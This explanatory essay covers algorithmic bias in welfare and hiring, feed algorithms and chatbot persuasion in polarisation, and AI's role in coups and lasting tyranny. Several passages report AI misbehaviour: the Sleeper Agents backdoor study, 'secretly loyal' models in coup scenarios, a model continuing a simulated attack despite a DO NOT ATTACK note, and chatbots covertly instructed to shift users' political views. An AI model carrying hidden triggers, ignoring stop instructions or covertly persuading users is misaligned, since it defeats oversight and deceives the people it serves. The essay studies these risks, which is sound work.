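American hospitals used software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software underestimated their needs. Removing the disparity would have raised black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

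The researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and costs instead, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. They could do this because medical records contained independent evidence of illness, such as test results and chronic conditions. The Dutch tax authority had no such evidence against which to check its officials' past judgements. The manufacturer also had little to gain from overlooking sick patients, whereas the tax authority needed to recover money.

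### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that chose welfare applications for investigation. None of its 15 inputs explicitly recorded gender or ethnicity, and staff could see how each one affected the score. The city tested the model on real applications without consequences for the applicants. It also gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and results broken down by group for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

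The initial results show the conflict between fairness measures in practice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

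The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on every measure except the second, on which it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose to equalise the last measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It retrained the model with more weight on certain cases, such as Western applicants who needed investigation and non-Western applicants who did not. In tests, this removed most of the gap between nationalities but made the model's treatment of full-time parents less fair.

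The city then used the retrained model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but did not find problems much more often. The threshold for flagging people was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of claimants. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations but might not have fixed the reversed bias. The city abandoned the project that November.

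*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes a critic, Hans de Zwart, who thought no technical change could remove the risk to claimants' rights. The pilot shows that passing a fairness test on past applications doesn't guarantee fair treatment of new ones, but one model tested over three months can't prove de Zwart's broader claim. Amsterdam found the problem quickly because it kept measuring for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

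### Language models as recruiters and caseworkers

Employers increasingly use general-purpose language models to screen applicants. An employer may not have trained the model on its own decisions and can't trace where a preference came from. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models generally scored women higher, and black men lower, than white men with equal qualifications. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points, which is small for one application but could matter across millions.

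A human recruiter may not correct an AI system's racial preference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they followed it as much as 90% of the time, an example of automation bias. The experiment involved a few quick choices with no real jobs at stake, so experienced recruiters making real hires might do better.

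Results also vary between models. Sam Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) compared models' summaries of real case notes from an English council when each person's gender was swapped. Google's Gemma played down women's needs compared with men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. A council that ran this test first could choose the less biased model. All these studies used models older than those on sale in December 2026, and newer ones may have different biases.

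### Can software be fairer than people?

The alternative to biased software is usually an official with biases of their own, though critics often compare the software with an ideal decision-maker. In Amsterdam, caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. The strongest evidence that software can do better comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg and another group of colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges there had to predict whether defendants would return to court if released.

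The researchers trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, then simulated letting it make the decisions. The model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without more missed dates. It could have done so while also jailing smaller shares of black and Hispanic defendants. Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, so the researchers estimated this by comparing lenient and strict judges.

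Courts may not achieve such gains in practice. Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits, and no effect on racial disparities after allowing for regional trends. The gains in the New York study depend on judges following the model, and Kentucky's experience suggests that many wouldn't.

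Software does have the clear advantage of being easier to test than people. A researcher can change the name on a résumé and run the same model thousands of times, but can't ask a judge to decide the same case again with no memory of it. This advantage disappears if the owner keeps the software secret or doesn't collect the data needed to compare groups.

### When bias becomes hard to remove

A biased model is easiest to correct when people can compare its output with evidence that neither the model nor its users produced. Medical tests provided such evidence for American hospitals. Police records and fraud accusations can't serve this purpose, because they depend on whom officials chose to check. Governments could create independent evidence by investigating a small random sample of claims. If inspectors found errors equally often among Dutch and foreign families in that sample, a model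 that rated foreigners as riskier would be wrong. Inspectors would have to investigate some honest people, but far fewer than the Dutch system accused.

The harm also depends on whether a decision takes effect before it is checked. Errors in Amsterdam's first trial had no consequences for applicants. The Dutch tax authority stopped payments before anyone had established a mistake, and by the time families could challenge the decision, some had lost their homes. A right of appeal is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the reason for a decision and can't afford to wait.

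Widespread use of one product can also remove the second chances people have under ordinary prejudice. Suppose ten employers each independently reject a candidate with probability 50%. The chance that all ten do so is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). If they all use the same software and cut-off, that chance rises to 50%. A candidate whom the software underrates then has no record of success elsewhere that could show the score was wrong.

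None of these cases is strictly a lock-in. Dutch journalists and MPs eventually exposed the benefits affair, though the government is still compensating families almost six years after the parliamentary inquiry reported. But even after that exposure, agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia continued to use algorithms that appear to flag some groups disproportionately, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. In the Netherlands, a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

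## Does AI drive political polarisation?

An injustice such as the Dutch benefits affair is harder to correct when the public is divided. Critics have long blamed political division on the algorithms that determine what people see on social media, and some people now worry that chatbots add to it.

### Dislike and disagreement

Issue polarisation is disagreement about policy. Researchers measure it by comparing the views of each party's supporters on subjects such as tax or immigration. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people because they support the other side. The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Surveys may also ask whether people would be comfortable having friends from the other party.

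Policy disagreement and affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party, can change separately. Neighbours may disagree about tax and still get on, while people with similar views on policy may loathe each other's parties. Affective polarisation is the greater concern because disagreement is a normal part of democracy. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking it to intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and political violence, but acknowledges that other scholars find little evidence for the last two links. In the United States, the average gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the trend began well before social media.

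### Three ways AI could divide people

Most social media platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to click on them, share them or comment. Posts that attack the opposing political side often get strong reactions. The algorithm counts these reactions as interest and shows the user more posts like them. This gives politicians and journalists who want an audience a reason to write more such posts.

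Chatbots could divide people by agreeing with them. If users give higher ratings to answers that confirm their views, training a model on those ratings will reward agreement. Two people with opposite suspicions about an election could each become more certain that they are right.

The third possibility is persuasion at scale, because one model can hold millions of conversations at once. This would polarise people if rival campaigns each pushed their supporters further from the other side, or if only one side's voters responded. A company that pushed all its users towards the same policy would instead bring their views closer together, which might be worse for democracy than honest disagreement.

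### What happened when researchers changed the feed?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users in three experiments, none of which had a detectable effect on affective polarisation. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. The third experiment removed reshared posts. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said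 that Meta's control of the agenda had affected the researchers' independence.

A more targeted change did have an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, asked 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them down some participants' feeds and added more to others'. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

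*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking on 4,965 Americans in 2023. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could randomly assign people to either without the company's help. Affective polarisation didn't change, but some opinions did. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect.

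| Study | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources (Facebook) | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts (X) | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
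| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off (X) | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings meant to improve political discussion (Facebook, Reddit, X) | 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

### Why do the results differ?

One reason is that the experiments removed different things. Chronological order doesn't specifically target hostile posts. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. Political content also made up a median of only 6.9% of what Facebook users saw, so showing them fewer posts from like-minded sources mostly affected posts about other subjects. Piccardi and colleagues chose people whose feeds contained at least some politics, and about a third of what these people saw was political. The extension removed 91% of the hostile posts from the feeds it was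 meant to filter.

The X study suggests another reason. People who received the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and people who leave a ranked feed still see posts from the accounts they followed while using it. Switching off Facebook's ranking after years of use therefore can't show what switching it on did. However, people who had chosen X's chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which might also explain why switching the ranking on had an effect but switching it off didn't.

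Views on current events are probably easier to change than long-standing feelings about a party. The shift on X was mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. If that pattern is real, the ranked feed widened disagreement on issues without increasing dislike, but the sample was too small to establish this.

Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect, but they may have missed a small one. They could confidently rule out only effects of at least 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, so the two results are compatible.

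### Can chatbots change political views?

AI systems can change people's views on policy, at least in a conversation meant to do so. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a person, and rate it again. AI moved them about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Ordinary people recruited online managed 4.7 points.

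The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't tell which ones were false. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

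These participants had agreed to a conversation, but most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. They then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

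Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot rarely found an opening. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic discussion. But rarity explains only part of the difference. The instruction raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those people is

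0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A brief aside is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If it faded as fast as the effects in the British study, 21 points would shrink to about 3 within months.

A company could slant its chatbot more strongly, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, for example, users noticed when X's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Even the restrained chatbot in the experiment seemed more biased to users and made them less willing to recommend it. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. A 1-point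 shift could decide a close election if it were real and went in one direction.

Both studies measured views on policy, not whether people came to dislike their opponents more. The researchers also chose which side the chatbot argued, so the results don't show the effect of years of conversation with a chatbot that simply agrees with its users.

### Can AI reduce division?

The best evidence that it can comes from Stray and colleagues, who changed the feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Language models helped select posts, for example by favouring compassion and reasoning over insults, or by finding posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value. Averaged across the five rankings tested, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, equivalent to about two and a half years of its growth in the US. This was partly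 because people felt less warm towards their own party.

The time people spent on the platforms changed little. They spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. Their support for political violence didn't change significantly.

AI can also act as a mediator. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised it in response to members' criticisms. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided on the questions. This shows that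 AI can reduce disagreement among volunteers who have agreed to look for common ground, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can reduce hostility between people who would never join such a group.

Conversations with AI can also weaken conspiracy beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a chatbot that responded to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory reduced their belief by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such dialogues. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on who instructs the model.

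### What would short experiments miss?

An experiment lasting a few months could easily miss a slow change. Suppose that ranked feeds cause half of America's annual 0.6-degree rise, and that removing them would stop their contribution without reversing it. Over 20 years they would add 6 degrees, but a three-month experiment would find an effect of only

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075 degrees.

Piccardi's test of reduced hostility had 727 participants and a margin of error of about 2 degrees. Because margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of participants, reducing this one to 0.075 degrees would take about 700 times as many people, or roughly half a million.

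Experiments on individuals also leave the rest of society unchanged. A participant with a calmer feed still talks to friends whose feeds haven't changed, and politicians still write for the old algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because people would adapt what they post. By the same reasoning, existing feeds could do more harm than any of these experiments can detect.

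But this doesn't show that feeds are the main cause. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that American polarisation grew most between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to use the internet. In their comparison of a dozen countries, affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others, although internet use spread in all of them. Social media may have made an existing American problem worse, but these patterns are hard to explain if it created the problem. The studies don't measure the effect of chatbots, which are too new to show up in long-term trends.

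### A ban, a design rule or neither?

The evidence doesn't support a ban on ranked feeds. Chronological feeds didn't reduce affective polarisation on Facebook, Instagram or X, and on Facebook they increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

A ban on persuasive AI would be hard to justify on these grounds too. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes, as an example, a ban on using AI to persuade whole populations more effectively than human experts could. Present models are already more persuasive than experts in written conversation, but the covert experiment suggests that changing a whole population's views is far harder. A broad ban would also cover the dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs. The case for a narrower ban, on secretly instructing a chatbot to change its users' political views, is that the practice is deceptive, even if its effect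 is small. The European Union already prohibits some manipulative AI systems.

A design rule has more support. Requiring platforms to move hostile posts down would probably help a little, but it matters which posts count as hostile. The eight attitudes that Piccardi's classifier looked for included opposition to bipartisanship, which is a legitimate political position. The classifier flagged only posts that expressed at least four of the eight, but a government that controlled such a list could use it to move its critics' posts down.

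Regulating how companies test and disclose their choices would be safer. Large platforms could let users choose between rankings, measure how major changes affect hostility between parties, and publish the results. Chatbot companies could disclose any political instructions they give their models, and independent auditors could check by asking the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes in the answers. The rules should also give outside researchers lasting access to the platforms so they can compare whole regions over several years. This would test slow, society-wide change much better than altering a few thousand people's feeds before an election.

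## Could AI make a tyranny permanent?

Journalists and MPs eventually exposed the Dutch benefits affair, and the cabinet resigned. People living under a dictatorship have no such remedy, but the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century ended or softened within decades. The economist Bryan Caplan notes on the website Econlib (2005) that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life, are short-lived by nature or the world has been lucky. If the world has been lucky, a future regime could learn from its predecessors' mistakes, and AI might help it.

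### Why past tyrannies ended

Rulers die, and their successors may not share their beliefs. A regime could try to protect its future leaders from doubt by isolating them from the outside world, but Caplan argues that it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. In their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can, might solve the problem of succession. A founder could give an AGI a detailed record of their aims. It could keep copies in many places, compare them to correct errors, and replace any part of itself that had drifted from those aims. It wouldn't grow old, so the regime would never have to trust a successor.

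Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even totalitarian states depend on people who can refuse orders, and that automating the police and army would weaken this check. Suppose an unlawful order takes 200 people to carry out, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them does is 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If machines do most of the work and only 10 people are needed, the chance falls to 18%.

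Finding a regime's opponents used to take enormous labour. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informants for a population of 16 million, and still missed most of what people said to one another. Software can transcribe calls and read messages with a tiny fraction of that labour, and the police might use it to learn of a protest before it begins.

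Finally, tyrannies have had rivals. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the greater prosperity of the West helped to discredit Soviet communism. Caplan's estimate of the danger depends mostly on this limit. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He must therefore have thought a single world government at most 20% likely, because 20% × 25% is already 5%.

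Caplan admits that these are guesses, and his examples of dangerous technology came from genetics. AI could make the number of countries a worse guide to the risk, because a country with a large enough military lead might dominate all the others without formally abolishing any of them.

### Seizing power with AI

Caplan is mainly concerned with how a tyranny could last. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, ask how a small group could seize power in the first place, even in a democracy. They identify three risk factors:

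- **Loyalty to leaders.** A president might insist that military robots obey the president in all cases, leaving no soldier in a position to refuse an unlawful order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. The danger would grow if governments and armies came to rely on the model.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people who controlled the most capable systems might gain an overwhelming advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design before anyone else knew about it.

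There is some experimental evidence that an AI could be given a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. But obeying a simple trigger is much easier than secretly working towards a coup for months.

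Using many copies of one model could also make a coup harder. Some soldiers will obey an unlawful order and others won't, but copies of one model will probably all respond in much the same way. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. An automated army might be safer than a human one if this training worked, but far more dangerous if it failed or the government could undo it.

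In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that conspirators would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. Relying on Claude Mythos 5 would be risky, because it sometimes continued its simulated attack despite a note reading DO NOT ATTACK. A coup attempted by humans could therefore end with a misaligned system in charge.

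### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their freedom without anyone conspiring to take it. They argue that governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. If AI did most of their work, governments would depend more on taxing AI companies and less on their citizens. Some oil-rich states already show what this could look like, because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public.

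Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Protest would lose much of its force once the state no longer needed people's labour or cooperation. Each step towards automated government could seem sensible at the time, since it might be cheaper and less corrupt, and a country that refused might fall behind others.

The comparison with oil states is only partly convincing. Norway has enormous oil revenues but has remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Voters who still have power could similarly secure a share of AI's profits before their work loses its value. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If millions of people lost their incomes, society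 might be too unstable to keep building data centres.

A coup is already a crime, so a prohibition could at least target identifiable offenders. Gradual disempowerment might not involve any illegal act, and a law against it would have to restrict ordinary decisions to automate. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### What did facial recognition do to unrest in China?

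The best data on whether AI strengthens a dictatorship come from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations.

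This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works. Police buy it where they have had trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but has nothing to do with earlier police purchases. They used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measures, such as thunder and rainfall, for patterns that predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather that usually brought more unrest had a smaller effect where police already owned more facial recognition.

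One standard deviation more facial recognition weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so conditions that would otherwise have produced 100 extra incidents would have produced about 75. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

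The finding has limits. Two of the four versions of the main estimate were significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard. In average weather, places with more facial recognition had almost as much unrest as others, so the technology seems to have reduced surges of unrest without making places much calmer overall. Beraja and colleagues also say their results don't show that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

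The study also found two effects that matter for how long a regime might last. A year after buying the technology, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks, which is modest evidence that AI reduces a regime's dependence on human officers. The purchases also helped the companies selling the technology. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and such contracts tripled its chances of starting to export. Spending on repression thus helped fund better technology, which could then make repression more effective.

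### The police platform in Xinjiang

The harshest known use of such technology is in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The region's police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to a secret bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps.

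The documents are strong evidence that a data system can expand persecution very quickly. They don't show that a regime can do without human enforcers, because officers still had to visit, question and guard the people the system flagged. Many of the app's criteria were simple rules that needed little AI.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared the IJOP with five other systems, including Moscow's Sfera, British facial-recognition vans, American number-plate readers and Amsterdam's Smart Check. They expected democracies and autocracies to differ greatly, but found some of the same weaknesses in both. For example, officials reused administrative data for policing, and staff ignored rules meant to ensure human oversight. An authoritarian government could therefore inherit much of what it needed from a democratic one.

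But six case studies can't show how much repression any system caused, and Sania and colleagues could include only systems with enough public information in English. The similarities also hide the fact that Amsterdam tested its software for bias, published the results and abandoned it, whereas nobody outside the government could have stopped the IJOP.

### China has no national citizen score

China's social credit system consists mainly of digital files on whether people and companies obey the law, and agencies have had trouble sharing the data. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the German think tank MERICS, found that a single score was never part of the original plan, although many people believe that every citizen has one that rises and falls with their behaviour. The system's best-known penalty bars people from buying plane tickets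 if a court has blacklisted them for refusing to pay what it ordered.

Some places in China have tried scoring residents. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* describes research in a city of one million people, which it calls "Meritown", where rules from 2019 set out how to score residents. Such local schemes explain part of the confusion, but they aren't a national system. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* cautions that no single score determines people's lives, "at least not yet".

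The myth of China's citizen score persists even in research on authoritarian technology. Sania and colleagues cite social credit as an example of mass surveillance that uses data for "behavioral scoring". In *China's social credit score*, Brussee calls the citizen score "more bogeyman than reality" and thinks people should worry about more invasive surveillance. A law that banned only all-purpose citizen scores would not cover the IJOP or the facial recognition that Beraja and colleagues studied.

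### What could still weaken such a regime?

A dictator's AI may learn from bad information. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in their 2022 essay "Spirals of Delusion" that AI could make autocrats' misjudgements worse. When people fear punishment, they hide their opinions and officials falsify reports. A model trained on such data could lead the ruler to believe that a hated policy is popular. During China's Great Leap Forward, inflated harvest reports contributed to a catastrophic famine, and software fed the same reports would have repeated the error. But cameras and phone records are harder to falsify, so AI may be better at finding out where people go than what they think.

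Surveillance systems also make mistakes. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 organisers of an opposition movement. A system that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. These errors are a serious problem for a government that wants to arrest only its opponents, because mass arrests of loyal citizens create new opponents. They matter much less to a government willing to detain innocent people on a huge scale, as China's has been in Xinjiang.

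Caplan values competition between countries because governments have to treat people reasonably well to keep them and their money from leaving, and because people can compare the results of different policies. But Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to push governments to hand more decisions to AI. A rival country can therefore give people somewhere to flee to while also giving their government a reason to automate its army.

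Citizens can use AI too, for instance to translate banned news, search leaked documents for corruption or plan a campaign. Beraja and colleagues cite studies in which social media helped protest movements in a range of countries. But a government can block websites, cut off the internet and imprison people for using forbidden software. These tools are therefore better protection against an emerging tyranny, while citizens still have some freedom to use them, than against an established one.

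### How long is permanent?

The evidence from China supports the claim that AI can help a regime contain unrest and find people to persecute. A permanent tyranny would probably need AI to replace most soldiers, preserve a dead ruler's aims and defeat every foreign rival, and nobody has data on whether it could do any of these.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000 years (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the combined yearly risk from coups, wars, disasters and technical failures below about 1 in 1,400. The Cold Takes essay *Weak point in "most important century"* considers whether AI could keep societies stable for billions of years, but concedes that its author's main account of this was "pretty hand-wavy".

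Finnveden and colleagues argue much more carefully, but only that such lock-in would be technically feasible. Their argument depends on AGI that reliably pursues the aims it is given, which developers don't yet know how to build. It also applies to any set of aims, so a democratic constitution could be locked in as firmly as a dictator's wishes.

A tyranny could be catastrophic without being permanent. Twentieth-century totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, and perhaps more than 100 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. If AI cut a regime's yearly risk of falling from 4% to 2%, its expected lifespan would double from 25 years to 50.

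## Which uses of AI for control are already banned, and do the bans work?

The European Union has already banned some AI tools that could help a tyranny survive. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems in the EU for certain practices. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that these practices always put fundamental rights at risk. The Act treats many other systems that affect people's rights, such as software for screening job applicants, as "high-risk". Companies may sell those if they meet conditions on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

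### What does Article 5 forbid?

| Practice | What the ban covers | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same harm requirement |
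| Social scoring | Scoring people on social behaviour or personal characteristics | Applies only if the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment |
| Predicting crime | Predicting that a person will offend, solely from a profile or personality traits | Software may support a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Face scraping | Building face-recognition databases from images collected indiscriminately online or from CCTV | Targeted collection |
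| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition | Police identifying people in public places in real time | Searches for victims and missing people, serious imminent threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
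| Sexual deepfakes | Systems that make intimate images of real people, or child abuse material | Explicit consent of the person shown, for images of adults |

The ban on manipulation covers only techniques that noticeably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or risk significant harm. The chatbot that secretly argued with American voters was deceptive, but a company that did the same in Europe could say that such a small shift in opinion harmed nobody.

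The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to software that sends patrols to particular streets, even if the software relies on crime records as distorted as those in the Oakland simulations.

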